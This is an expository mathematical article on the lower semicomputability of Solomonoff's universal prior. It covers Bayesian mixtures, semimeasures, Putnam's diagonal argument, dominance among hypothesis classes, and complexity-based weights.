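# Lower Semicomputability of the Universal Prior and Its Use in Self-Referential Agents

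## Bayesian mixtures, programs that never halt, and degrees of computability

The universal prior assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols, and so can be used to predict the next symbol of any sequence. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. It gives a positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and takes the weighted average of their predictions. No program can compute the resulting probabilities to a precision chosen in advance. A program can only produce increasing lower bounds that approach the true value, without indicating how close they are. This limitation matters most to theorists who use the prior in a model of a rational agent. Such an agent may not be among the hypotheses it considers, and then nothing guarantees that it can learn to predict itself or other agents built the same way.

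### Averaging over predictors

Before each bit of a sequence arrives, a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. The product of the probabilities it assigned to the bits that occurred is ν(x), the probability of the whole string x. Conversely, the ratio ν(xa)/ν(x) gives the probability of the symbol a after x. A predictor and an assignment of probabilities to strings are therefore equivalent, and either can serve as a hypothesis about the sequence.

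A Bayesian mixture combines many hypotheses into one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets it up for any countable class, meaning a class whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis ν gets a weight w_ν greater than zero, the weights sum to at most 1, and the mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), with the sum running over all hypotheses in the class.

Predicting with the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x) amounts to Bayesian learning. After each symbol, every hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the symbol, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

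Log-loss is the usual measure of how well the mixture predicts. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that occurred incurs a loss of −log p, with logarithms to base 2. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for 1. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss of ν over a string x is −log ν(x).

No term in the sum that defines ξ is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

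ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every string x.

This relation is dominance: one assignment is at least a fixed positive multiple of another on every string. Taking −log of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) − log w_ν.

The mixture's total loss thus exceeds that of ν by at most −log w_ν. For a hypothesis with weight 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits, however long the sequence is.

A mixture of two hypotheses illustrates the bound. It gives weight 1/8 to "every bit is 1" and weight 7/8 to "the bits are fair coin flips", and the actual sequence consists only of 1s. The mixture initially assigns probability 9/16 to the next bit being 1. After ten 1s, that probability is about 99.7%, and the mixture's total loss is 2.99 bits, compared with zero for the correct hypothesis. As the sequence continues, the total loss approaches 3 bits but never reaches it.

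The bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever its source. If the data do come from a hypothesis in the class, the mixture's predictions also converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives this from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. But if every hypothesis in the class predicts badly, the mixture may too, and its loss can exceed that of a hypothesis with weight 2^(−1000) by a thousand bits. It is therefore natural to want the class to include everything that anyone could ever use to make predictions, which leads to considering computer programs.

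### Turing machines, halting and oracles

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares that hold one symbol each. At each step the machine reads one square, then follows a finite table of rules that determines, from the current state and symbol, what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The definition puts no limit on memory or running time, so a proof that no Turing machine can do something also shows that no real computer can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, anything computable is computable by a Turing machine. Each machine has a finite description, so the machines form a countable list, and a mixture can range over all of them.

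A program may run forever because it is searching for a number that does not exist or is stuck in a loop, and no general method can tell such programs from those that eventually halt. To prove this, suppose that a program H could correctly determine whether any given program halts on any given input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if p halts, and stops if p does not. When given its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. Alan Turing's original result of 1936 concerned the closely related problem of deciding whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol. His machines had no halting state, which later work by Emil Post added to the definition.

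If a program does halt, however, we can find that out by running it for long enough. We can do this for all programs at once by running the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This procedure eventually finds every program that halts, but if a program has not halted yet, we cannot in general tell whether it ever will.

Logicians study what lies beyond this barrier by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. The machine writes a question on a special tape, and its next move depends on the answer. An oracle for the halting problem could determine whether any ordinary program halts, but not whether a machine equipped with the same oracle halts, because the argument about D still works when both programs include the oracle. The article *Alan Turing* notes that Turing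 made this point in 1939. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), oracles may randomize their answers, so an oracle is fully described by the probability that it answers "yes" to each question.

### Machines that predict, and probability that goes missing

Hypotheses about a sequence are often probabilistic, so representing them as programs requires a machine with a source of randomness. A probabilistic Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine with an extra tape of random bits. Wyeth and colleagues use such a machine T to sample the next symbol. T reads the history x and prints a symbol, and λ_T(a|x) is the probability that it prints a and nothing else. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the machine's probability for the whole string.

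Suppose a machine reads two random bits at each step. If both are 0, it enters an endless loop. Otherwise it reads a third random bit and prints it. At the first step, the machine loops with probability 1/4 and prints a fair bit with probability 3/4, so the strings 0 and 1 each have probability 3/8. The empty string has probability 1, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine never prints a bit. Similarly, 00 and 01 have probability 9/64 each. Their sum is 3/32 less than the 3/8 for 0, and this difference is the probability that the machine prints 0 and then loops.

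An assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. It satisfies

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every string x,

with the obvious extension to larger alphabets, where an ordinary probability measure would require equality. The difference between the two sides is the missing probability at x. Some papers call it semimeasure loss, among them *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Wyeth and Hutter (2025). Their own small example loses half of the probability before the first symbol and nothing afterwards, like a fair coin that someone may or may not start flipping. The machine above is worse off, since it keeps losing a quarter of whatever is left: all strings of length n together receive (3/4)^n, which shrinks to zero.

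Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can discard the defective machines and keep only those that always print something, because it would have to solve the halting problem. For any program p, we can build a machine that first runs p to the end and then prints a fair bit. This machine acts as a fair coin if p halts, but prints nothing if p runs forever, so its output probabilities then sum to zero. An algorithm that recognised the machines that always print something would therefore also recognise the programs that halt. This means that any mechanical procedure for going through all probabilistic programs has to include the defective ones. The loss bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that probabilities sum to one.

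### How closely a program can approach a number

A function f is estimable if some program can compute it to any precision requested in advance, which is the best case short of an exact answer. Formally, there is a computable φ(x, k) that differs from f(x) by less than 1/k, for every k. For example, a program can compute π to a thousand digits, or any other requested number, and then stop. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, called numbers of this kind computable, and many papers still do. The term "estimable" avoids confusion with functions whose exact values a machine can print.

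A function f is lower semicomputable when a program can produce guesses φ(x, 1), φ(x, 2), φ(x, 3), … that never decrease and that converge to f(x). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also calls such functions "enumerable". The definition gives no bound on how far the guess at stage k is from f(x). The standard example is the halting probability Ω, introduced by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Ω is the probability that a program made of random bits halts, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. This condition lets a machine reading random bits detect when it has a complete program. Each program of length n comes up with probability 2^(−n), so Ω is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that halt. We can approximate Ω by running all programs in turn as described above, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls dovetailing,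 and adding 2^(−n) whenever a program of length n halts. The running total never decreases and converges to Ω.

Every estimable function is lower semicomputable. Wyeth and colleagues give the conversion: subtract the permitted error from each estimate and keep the largest result so far,

φ′(x, k) = max over j ≤ k of (φ(x, j) − 1/j).

Each estimate is off by less than 1/j, so subtracting 1/j from it gives a lower bound on f(x). The maximum of these bounds cannot decrease as k grows, and it converges to f(x) because 1/j goes to zero. For π, the estimates 3.1, 3.14 and 3.141, accurate to within 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, give the lower bounds 3.0, 3.13 and 3.140.

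The converse fails because Ω is lower semicomputable but not estimable. Suppose a program could estimate Ω to any precision. To find out whether a given program p of length 10 halts, we could get an estimate e that is off by less than 1/4096, then run all programs in parallel until the running total passes e − 1/4096. The total must pass this value because it converges to Ω, which is larger. Less than 2/4096 of Ω is then still to come. If p halted later, it would add 2^(−10), which is 4/4096, so p has either halted already or never will. The same method works for any length with a sufficiently fine estimate, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

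Limit computability is weaker still. It requires only that a program's guesses converge, and they may move both up and down along the way. Take the share of Ω that comes from programs whose first bit is 0. Each newly found halting program that begins with 0 raises the guess, and each one that begins with 1 lowers it. The guesses eventually settle, but no one knows at any stage how close they are. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be good if the program has run long enough. They also note that limit computability is the last level an ordinary Turing machine can approach. Anything beyond it needs some form of halting oracle.

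A function is estimable if we can compute both rising and falling approximations that converge to its value, since we can continue until the two are as close as required. Any lower semicomputable probability measure ν is therefore estimable. For a string x of length n, ν(x) equals 1 minus the total probability of the other strings of length n, so rising approximations for those strings give falling approximations for ν(x). A lower semicomputable semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty string but is not estimable must therefore be missing probability somewhere.

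Probabilistic machines produce exactly the next-symbol probabilities that can be approximated from below. An algorithm can approximate λ_T(a|x) from below by running T on every possible beginning of its random tape and adding 2^(−l) each time a run prints a and halts after reading l random bits. For the hanging machine, three of the eight possible triples of bits make it print 0, so the total rises to 3/8. Wyeth and colleagues also prove the converse, that any next-symbol probabilities with such approximations come from a probabilistic machine. As the estimates rise, the machine turns each increase into a segment of that length, labelled with its symbol, and lays the segments end to end on the line from 0 to 1. It picks a random point on the line and prints the label of the segment that contains it. If each bit has probability 3/8, the segments cover 3/4 of the line, and the machine searches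 forever when the point falls in the last quarter.

The equivalence concerns probabilities for the next symbol given the history, which is a stricter requirement than lower semicomputability for whole strings. The probability of a whole string can be lower semicomputable while the ratio of two such probabilities is not, because the estimated ratio falls when the estimate of its denominator rises. Sterkenburg therefore generates the wider class with monotone machines, which turn a stream of random bits into a stream of output and never take back a printed symbol. These machines produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The universal prior, usually written M, belongs to this class and dominates every other member.

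Theorists who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether the weights in M must depend on complexity, how to treat the missing probability, and whether an agent must belong to its own hypothesis class. The usual weights are 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a general definition that allows any positive, lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1, and Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity adds anything to dominance. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or as ignorance about what comes next, which Wyeth and Hutter find equally natural. One can also remove it by rescaling. Wyeth and colleagues want the class to contain the best strategies of the agents that reason with it, and they obtain such a class from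 a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may consult that same oracle. Sterkenburg sees less need for this because, if the predictor doesn't have to be computable, a mixture over all computable measures already learns every computable pattern, even though the mixture is not itself a computable measure.

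## The case for a prior that can only be approximated from below

The Bayesian mixture over any countable class of hypotheses dominates every member of the class, but whether it belongs to the class depends on the class. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* calls a semimeasure "universal" only if it belongs to the class and dominates every member. Solomonoff, Levin and Hutter use the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, which has a universal member, rather than the more obvious class of estimable measures, which has none.

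The convergence theorem assumes that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses. As Hutter (2003) explains in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, this assumption gets weaker as the class of hypotheses grows, but if the class grows too large, no program can even approximate the mixture. Hutter considers it unimportant in itself for prediction whether the mixture belongs to the class, and asks only that the mixture be computable in some sense. Sterkenburg describes a reason to give membership more weight. If the class stands for all the prediction methods anyone could use, and we want a method that does nearly as well as any of them, then the mixture must be in the class to be a method anyone could use.

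### No estimable predictor dominates the rest

Sterkenburg traces the central argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives a version for semimeasures.

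Let ρ be any estimable semimeasure. We can assume that ρ gives every string a positive probability, since otherwise it would not dominate the fair coin. A program can then estimate the ratios ρ(0|x) and ρ(1|x) to any desired precision. We use these estimates to build, one bit at a time, a sequence that ρ predicts badly.

After the bits x, the two probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. A program can't always tell which, because no finite estimate can show on which side of 1/2 a number lies if it is exactly 1/2. A small tolerance solves this. The program estimates ρ(0|x) to within 0.05. If the estimate is at most 0.55, then ρ(0|x) is at most 0.6, and the next bit is 0. Otherwise ρ(0|x) is above 0.5, so ρ(1|x) is below 0.5, and the next bit is 1. Either way, ρ gave the chosen bit a probability of at most 0.6, and after n bits

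ρ(x₁x₂…xₙ) ≤ 0.6ⁿ.

The sequence is computable, since we have just described a program for it. Let δ be the measure that gives probability 1 to every beginning of this sequence and 0 to all other strings. If ρ dominated δ, there would be a fixed w > 0 with 0.6ⁿ ≥ w for every n. But 0.6ⁿ shrinks to zero and is below 10⁻²² at n = 100. The log-loss of ρ is at least 0.73 bits on every symbol, while that of δ is zero.

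Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n bits, of which k were 0, it gives the next 0 a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). These probabilities are exact fractions, so a program can compare them and always output the less probable bit, choosing 0 in a tie. The result is the obvious pattern 010101…. Laplace's rule gives its first ten bits a probability of 1/2772, which is lower than the 1/1024 from guessing at random. A more sophisticated predictor would predict this pattern well, but the same construction then produces a more complicated sequence that it predicts badly.

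Adding the troublesome sequence to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. The average of ρ and δ is estimable and predicts that sequence well, but it has a troublesome sequence of its own. Letting ρ's probabilities sum to less than 1 doesn't help either, as long as ρ has to be estimable, because the argument doesn't depend on their sum. Hutter's theorem gives a stronger result than the question requires, namely that no estimable semimeasure dominates even the class of measures whose values a program can compute exactly.

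### Why no program can list the computable measures

The estimable measures form a countable class, so they have a mixture that dominates them all. By the argument above, this mixture cannot be estimable. If a program could list the estimable measures as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and estimate μᵢ(x) to any precision given i and x, then the mixture Σ 2^(−i) μᵢ(x) would be estimable too, even though the sum is infinite. The first 20 terms would give its value to within one millionth, because the weights of the remaining terms add up to only 2^(−20). Since the mixture can't be estimable, no program can produce such a list, although the list exists as a mathematical object.

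Sterkenburg compares this with a basic fact about functions on the natural numbers. If a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return an answer for every input, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable and differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if we also admit functions that are undefined for some inputs. A program can list this larger class by going through all program texts. The function g is still computable in this wider sense, so it is on the list, say at position m. Then g(m) = g(m) + 1, which only means that g is undefined at m.

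Levin did the same for probabilities by letting them sum to less than one, so that the missing probability corresponds to the undefined answer. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* draws a similar parallel with sets of numbers. There is a universal set among those whose members a program can list, but not among those for which a program can decide membership.

### Listing the lower semicomputable semimeasures

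Most programs do not approximate a semimeasure, and no algorithm can identify exactly those that do. The solution is to modify every program's output so that it approximates a semimeasure, leaving the output unchanged if it already does.

We can treat the numbers that any program p prints as proposed lower bounds on the probabilities of strings. At stage k, we run p for k steps and make a table of all strings up to length k. Each string gets the largest number p has printed for it so far, or 0 if there is none. We then work from the longest strings to the shortest. If the value of a string x is less than the sum of the values of its continuations x0 and x1, we raise it to that sum. If the value of the empty string is then at most 1, we accept the new table. Otherwise, we reject it and keep the last accepted table forever.

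Every accepted table satisfies the semimeasure inequalities, and the values never fall from one stage to the next, so the limit is a lower semicomputable semimeasure whatever p outputs. Suppose p supplies correct lower bounds that converge to a semimeasure ν. Raising the value of x to the sum of the values of its continuations never takes it above ν(x), because ν(x) is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1). The value of the empty string therefore never exceeds 1, we accept every table, and the limit is ν. If we only checked the inequalities, without raising any values, we could reject a correct program, because the sum of p's bounds for 0 and 1 may exceed its bound for the empty string at every stage.

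Suppose a faulty program outputs the value 1/2 for the string 0, then 1/2 for the string 1, and much later 3/4 for the string 0. We reject the last value because it would bring the total to 5/4. If the program outputs nothing for longer strings, the accepted values represent the hypothesis that there will be one fair bit and then nothing.

Applying this repair to every program gives a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … of exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Hutter credits the result to Levin. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) uses the same two stages for conditional probabilities, first listing all lower semicomputable functions and then altering those whose sums are too large. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin (2026) likewise freezes an approximation at the last stage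 where its sum is at most 1. Each function appears on the list infinitely often because infinitely many programs approximate it (*Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, 2013). The list also includes every computable measure, but only as programs that supply rising lower bounds.

### The mixture that belongs to its own class

With this list, we can define

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−i) νᵢ(x), with the sum running over the whole list.

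To approximate ξ(x) at stage k, a program adds up 2^(−i) times the stage-k value of νᵢ(x) for i from 1 to k. The terms never decrease and new terms are never negative, so the approximations rise towards ξ(x). Every νᵢ satisfies the semimeasure inequality, and so does their sum with positive weights. So ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it dominates every νᵢ with the constant 2^(−i). *On Gács' quantum algorithmic entropy* (2014) gives the proof with these weights. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) allows any positive computable weights that sum to at most 1, so a dominant member exists whether or not the weights favour simple hypotheses.

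Because ξ is in the class, it also appears on the list, so the mixture gives itself a positive weight. The list runs over programs, and one of them approximates ξ. At stage k, that program simulates every program it has reached, possibly including itself, for only k steps. It can therefore compute the next approximation without the finished value of ξ, which keeps the construction from being circular.

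Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, construct a dominant semimeasure by feeding random bits to a universal monotone machine U. For every monotone machine T, there is a string q that makes U behave like T on the rest of its input. The random input has probability 2^(−l) of beginning with q, where l is the length of q. The probability that U's output begins with x is therefore at least 2^(−l) times the probability that T's output does. If q has 20 bits, the factor is about one in a million. The semimeasure from U and the mixture ξ both belong to the class and dominate it, so each dominates the other, and either can serve as the universal prior M.

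### The diagonal argument applied to M

A program that tries to build the troublesome sequence for M eventually gets stuck. At each step it has to find a bit to which M gives at most 0.6, but it only has rising lower bounds. At the first step, a lower bound above 0.4 on M(1) would be enough, because M(0) and M(1) sum to at most 1, so M(0) would be below 0.6. But the sum can be less than 1, so M(0) and M(1) may both be at most 0.4. Either bit would then do, but neither lower bound ever passes 0.4, and the program runs forever without choosing a bit. This cannot happen with a proper measure, because subtracting the lower bounds for the other strings from 1 gives upper bounds that converge to the true value. For M, the same subtraction gives valid upper bounds, but they may stay too high.

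The troublesome sequence still exists, and M predicts it badly, but no program can compute it. If one could, the measure concentrated on the sequence would be in the class, and M would dominate that measure, which contradicts the bound 0.6ⁿ. M can therefore belong to its own class without contradiction, and the argument instead proves that M isn't estimable.

Sterkenburg doubts that having a computable approximation makes M a usable method. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. If no program decides, it is hard to see how the approximation helps make the method usable. The objection is correct about any particular way of stopping, but it doesn't affect M as a standard of comparison, because the dominance theorem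 concerns the limit.

### Why a larger class can fail again

The sequence that M predicts badly is limit computable, so enlarging the class to all limit-computable measures would cover it, but Hutter proves that this larger class has no dominant member. He first shows that a function is limit computable exactly when a program with an oracle for the halting problem can estimate it.

For one direction, suppose that a program's guesses converge to f(x), and that we want f(x) to within 1/100. We search for a stage m and a fraction y such that every guess from stage m onwards is within 1/100 of y. To test a pair, we use the oracle to check that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. Some pair must pass because the guesses converge, and its y is within 1/100 of f(x).

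Conversely, suppose a program estimates f(x) using the oracle. An ordinary program can imitate it by provisionally answering each oracle query with "halts" if the queried program has halted within t steps, and "does not halt" otherwise. For a given precision, the computation consults the oracle only finitely many times, so as t grows, these answers all become correct and the output settles.

The diagonal argument works unchanged if every program in it can consult the halting oracle. For any limit-computable ρ, a program with the oracle can build a sequence by repeatedly adding a bit to which ρ gives probability at most 0.6. This sequence is limit computable, and ρ does not dominate the measure concentrated on it. Limit-computable semimeasures fail for the same reason as estimable ones. In both cases, whatever is enough to evaluate ρ is also enough to construct a sequence whose measure ρ does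 not dominate.

Hutter also found a direct proof for probabilities on whole numbers, reported in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Given a limit-computable P that is positive everywhere, he divides the numbers into intervals, the nth of which has at least 2n members. In each interval, a new assignment Q gives the number least probable under P about n times the probability P gives it. The interval is long enough that Q's total stays within P's total. The approximations to P move up and down, so the least probable number may keep changing. Hutter therefore changes the number chosen for Q only after the relevant values have moved by about a factor of 2, which ensures that Q eventually settles. At the chosen number in the nth interval, Q is at least n/2 times P, so P does not dominate Q with any fixed constant.

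The problem remains with stronger oracles. Sterkenburg notes that it recurs at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks functions by how far they are from being computable. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states that for any deterministic oracle A, the semimeasures that a program with A can approximate from below have a dominant member, but no program with A can compute its predictions. A stronger oracle makes these predictions computable, but it also enlarges the class, and no program with the stronger oracle can compute the predictions of the new dominant member.

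### Which classes have a dominant member

Hutter compared seven classes, checking for each pair whether some member of one dominates every member of the other. Only one of them, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, contains a member that dominates its whole class. Schmidhuber found a larger class that also has this property. A semimeasure belongs to it if a program can approximate from below the total probability of everything at or after any string x in alphabetical order. For a proper measure and strings of length two, the total for 01 is the combined probability of 01, 10 and 11. The probability of 01 alone is this total minus the total for 10. Its approximation may fall, because the approximation to the total being subtracted can rise faster than the other.

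Schmidhuber calls such semimeasures cumulatively enumerable. He lists them using a similar repair, accepting new totals from a program only if they respect alphabetical order, and then takes a weighted sum. This sum dominates M. It also corresponds, up to constant factors, to feeding random bits to a universal machine that may revise its output as long as it never moves backwards in alphabetical order. For example, the machine can change 01 to 10 but not 10 to 01.

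| Class of hypotheses | Does a member dominate the class? | Where to find a dominating assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable measures | No | Among the lower semicomputable semimeasures (M) |
| Estimable semimeasures | No | Among the lower semicomputable semimeasures (M) |
| Lower semicomputable measures | No, because they are the same as the estimable measures | Among the lower semicomputable semimeasures (M) |
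| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, M | In the class itself, and among the limit-computable measures (M rescaled) |
| Cumulatively enumerable semimeasures | Yes, Schmidhuber's mixture | In the class itself |
| Limit-computable measures | No | Only beyond the limit-computable semimeasures |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | No | Only beyond the limit-computable semimeasures |

A program can provide guaranteed lower bounds on M's probabilities, but not in general on those of the members of Schmidhuber's larger class. This is a better argument for stopping at M than the fact that M dominates its class, because Schmidhuber's result means that M's class is not the only one with a dominant member. Hutter also observes that there is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate. Any such semimeasure fails to dominate the measure concentrated on some limit-computable sequence,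 and averaging the two gives a limit-computable semimeasure that dominates more.

### The price

The class had to include hypotheses that lose probability. If we kept only the proper measures among the lower semicomputable semimeasures, we would be back to the estimable measures, where the diagonal argument rules out a dominant member. Levin's 1984 text describes the additional hypotheses as random processes that may stop after finitely many terms. Sterkenburg considers them mainly a formal necessity, introduced to get a weaker kind of computability that permits a universal member.

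M cannot avoid the loss either, since a lower semicomputable measure would be estimable, and M is not. Hutter also points out that, for every string x, some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing anything else. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is strictly less than M(x). The probabilities that M gives to the next bit therefore always add up to less than 1, even when the data come from a source that never stops.

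## Whether the weights should follow complexity

The mixture that dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures used the weights 2^(−i), where i is a hypothesis's position on the list. It may therefore lose up to i bits more than hypothesis i, a poor guarantee when i is one million. Most authors instead use complexity weights, which depend on the length of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. These are the largest lower semicomputable weights, up to a constant factor. However, much cruder weights give an equally good mixture up to a constant, because M is itself one of the hypotheses.

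### Programs that mark their own end

If every binary string counts as a program, weighting hypotheses by giving each program of length n the weight 2^(−n) makes the total infinite, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and so each length contributes 1. The usual remedy is to admit only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another, as in the definition of Ω. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Many authors call such programs self-delimiting. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, traces machines of this kind to Levin and Peter Gács, and independently to Chaitin.

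Kraft's inequality states that the sum of 2^(−length) over a prefix-free set is at most 1. The proof uses an endless sequence of fair coin flips, which begins with a given program of length n with probability 2^(−n). The sequence cannot begin with two different programs from the set, because one would then be the beginning of the other. These events exclude each other, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

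The complexity weights use a fixed universal machine for self-delimiting programs, which can simulate any other machine of this kind after reading a suitable prefix. K(i) is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print i and halt, and the complexity weight of hypothesis number i is 2^(−K(i)). Hutter similarly defines K(ν) for a semimeasure ν as the length of the shortest self-delimiting description of a machine that approximates ν.

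We can approximate K(i) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has printed i. Each time this length falls, 2^(−length) rises, until it reaches 2^(−K(i)). Complexity weights are therefore lower semicomputable. Their sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, since each number contributes only its shortest program. The sum is strictly less than 1 because a program generated by coin flips may never halt.

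No program can compute K, however. If one could, a second program could search for the first number with K above one million and print it. The second program would need only the search procedure and the figure "one million", which might take a few thousand bits. But no program of one million bits or fewer can print that number. The weights 2^(−K(i)) aren't estimable either, because K(i) is a whole number, so a sufficiently fine estimate of the weight would determine it.

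### Weights with an unknown sum

Lower semicomputable weights that sum to exactly 1 are estimable, for the same reason that lower semicomputable measures are. Once the lower bounds add up to more than 0.99, for example, each weight is less than 0.01 above its bound. The same method works for any sum that a program can estimate. Since complexity weights are not estimable, neither is their sum S.

Dividing the weights by S would make them sum to 1, but they would still not be estimable. Suppose a program could estimate 2^(−K(i))/S for every i. K(1) is a fixed whole number, so some program contains its value as a constant, even if we do not know which one. That program could then estimate S by dividing 2^(−K(1)) by the estimate of 2^(−K(1))/S, which is impossible. The rescaled weights are limit computable but not even lower semicomputable, because lower semicomputable weights that sum to 1 are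 estimable.

The weights don't need to be rescaled for prediction, because multiplying them all by the same number multiplies ξ(xa) and ξ(x) equally, and the number cancels in the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x). If estimable weights with a sum of 1 are wanted, 1/(i(i+1)) works, and a program can compute it exactly. Each of these weights equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1.

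### The largest lower semicomputable weights

Complexity weights can lower the bound on extra loss for a hypothesis whose number has a short description, such as 2^20. For this hypothesis, the bound is more than a million bits with the weight 2^(−i) and about 40 bits with 1/(i(i+1)). With the complexity weight 2^(−K(i)), the bound is K(2^20) bits. A program can describe the number as "2 to the 20", and 20 in binary is 10100. Putting four zeros in front, to indicate that four more digits follow the first 1, gives the self-delimiting string 000010100. This takes nine bits, plus a constant c for the instruction to raise 2 to the given power, so K(2^20) is at most 9 + c.

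The constant c depends on the machine, and if it exceeds about 31 bits, this description gains nothing over the simple weights. But c is the same for every power of 2. For hypothesis number 2^1000, the simple weight corresponds to about 2,000 bits, while the description is 19 + c bits long.

According to the coding theorem, this advantage is general. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) states one form of the theorem, in which 2^(−K) is lower semicomputable and dominates every other lower semicomputable assignment of weights that sum to at most 1.

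The proof turns any such weights w into programs. When the lower bound on w_i first passes 2^(−k), we reserve an unused program of length k + 1 for i. If w_i is 0.3, the bound eventually passes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so i gets programs of 3, 4, 5 and more bits. The sum of 2^(−length) over these programs is 1/4, which is below 0.3. In general, the sum for each i is less than w_i, so the sum over all reserved programs is less than 1. By a known theorem, we can then always assign the next program without breaking the prefix-free condition. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) credits this theorem to Levin, Chaitin and Claus-Peter Schnorr.

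The shortest program for i is at most 2 bits longer than −log w_i. The universal machine can run it after an introduction of some fixed length d, which gives

K(i) ≤ −log w_i + 2 + d, or equivalently 2^(−K(i)) ≥ w_i / 2^(d+2).

The introduction has to describe the weights w, so d can be large. For example, if someone gave weight 1/2 to a single hypothesis with K = 1000, complexity weights would do 999 bits worse on it, and d would have to be large enough to cover that difference. The theorem therefore compares whole assignments of weights and guarantees little about any particular hypothesis.

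### Cruder weights with the same guarantee

Let ζ be the mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with the weights 1/(i(i+1)). M is one of these semimeasures, so it has some position m on the list. Combining its weight with Hutter's bound for M gives

ζ(x) ≥ M(x)/(m(m+1)) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)/(m(m+1)).

The loss of ζ therefore exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) + log(m(m+1)) bits. If M is in position 1,000, the last term is about 20 bits. The bound for hypothesis number 2^1000 is then 39 + c bits, while the bound from the hypothesis's own weight is about 2,000 bits. M may be much further down the list, but that term is still the same for every hypothesis and sequence. The same reasoning applies to any positive lower semicomputable weights, including 2^(−i).

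A hypothesis contributes more to the mixture than its listed weight, because it also contributes through M and every other mixture on the list. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* extends this to mixtures of universal mixtures and proves that they form the same class of priors as before, for any positive lower semicomputable weights, as long as every universal mixture is on the list.

In a class without a dominant member, the weights can matter much more. Suppose hypothesis i predicts a 1 at position i and 0s everywhere else. Once the 1 has appeared, only one hypothesis remains, and the mixture has lost exactly −log w_i bits. If the 1 is at position 2^20, the loss is over a million bits with weights 2^(−i) and about 40 bits with weights 1/(i(i+1)). This small class contains no mixture that could make up the difference. Whether a class contains its own mixture also affects the choice of weights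 for priors built with a reflective oracle.

### Random programs

Solomonoff's definition of M doesn't mention weights. It feeds fair coin flips to a universal monotone machine U, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), with the sum running over the minimal programs p for which the output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if no shorter beginning of it produces x. Levin showed in his doctoral thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), that coin flips fed to a suitable machine can generate any computable measure. With a universal machine, they generate a mixture.

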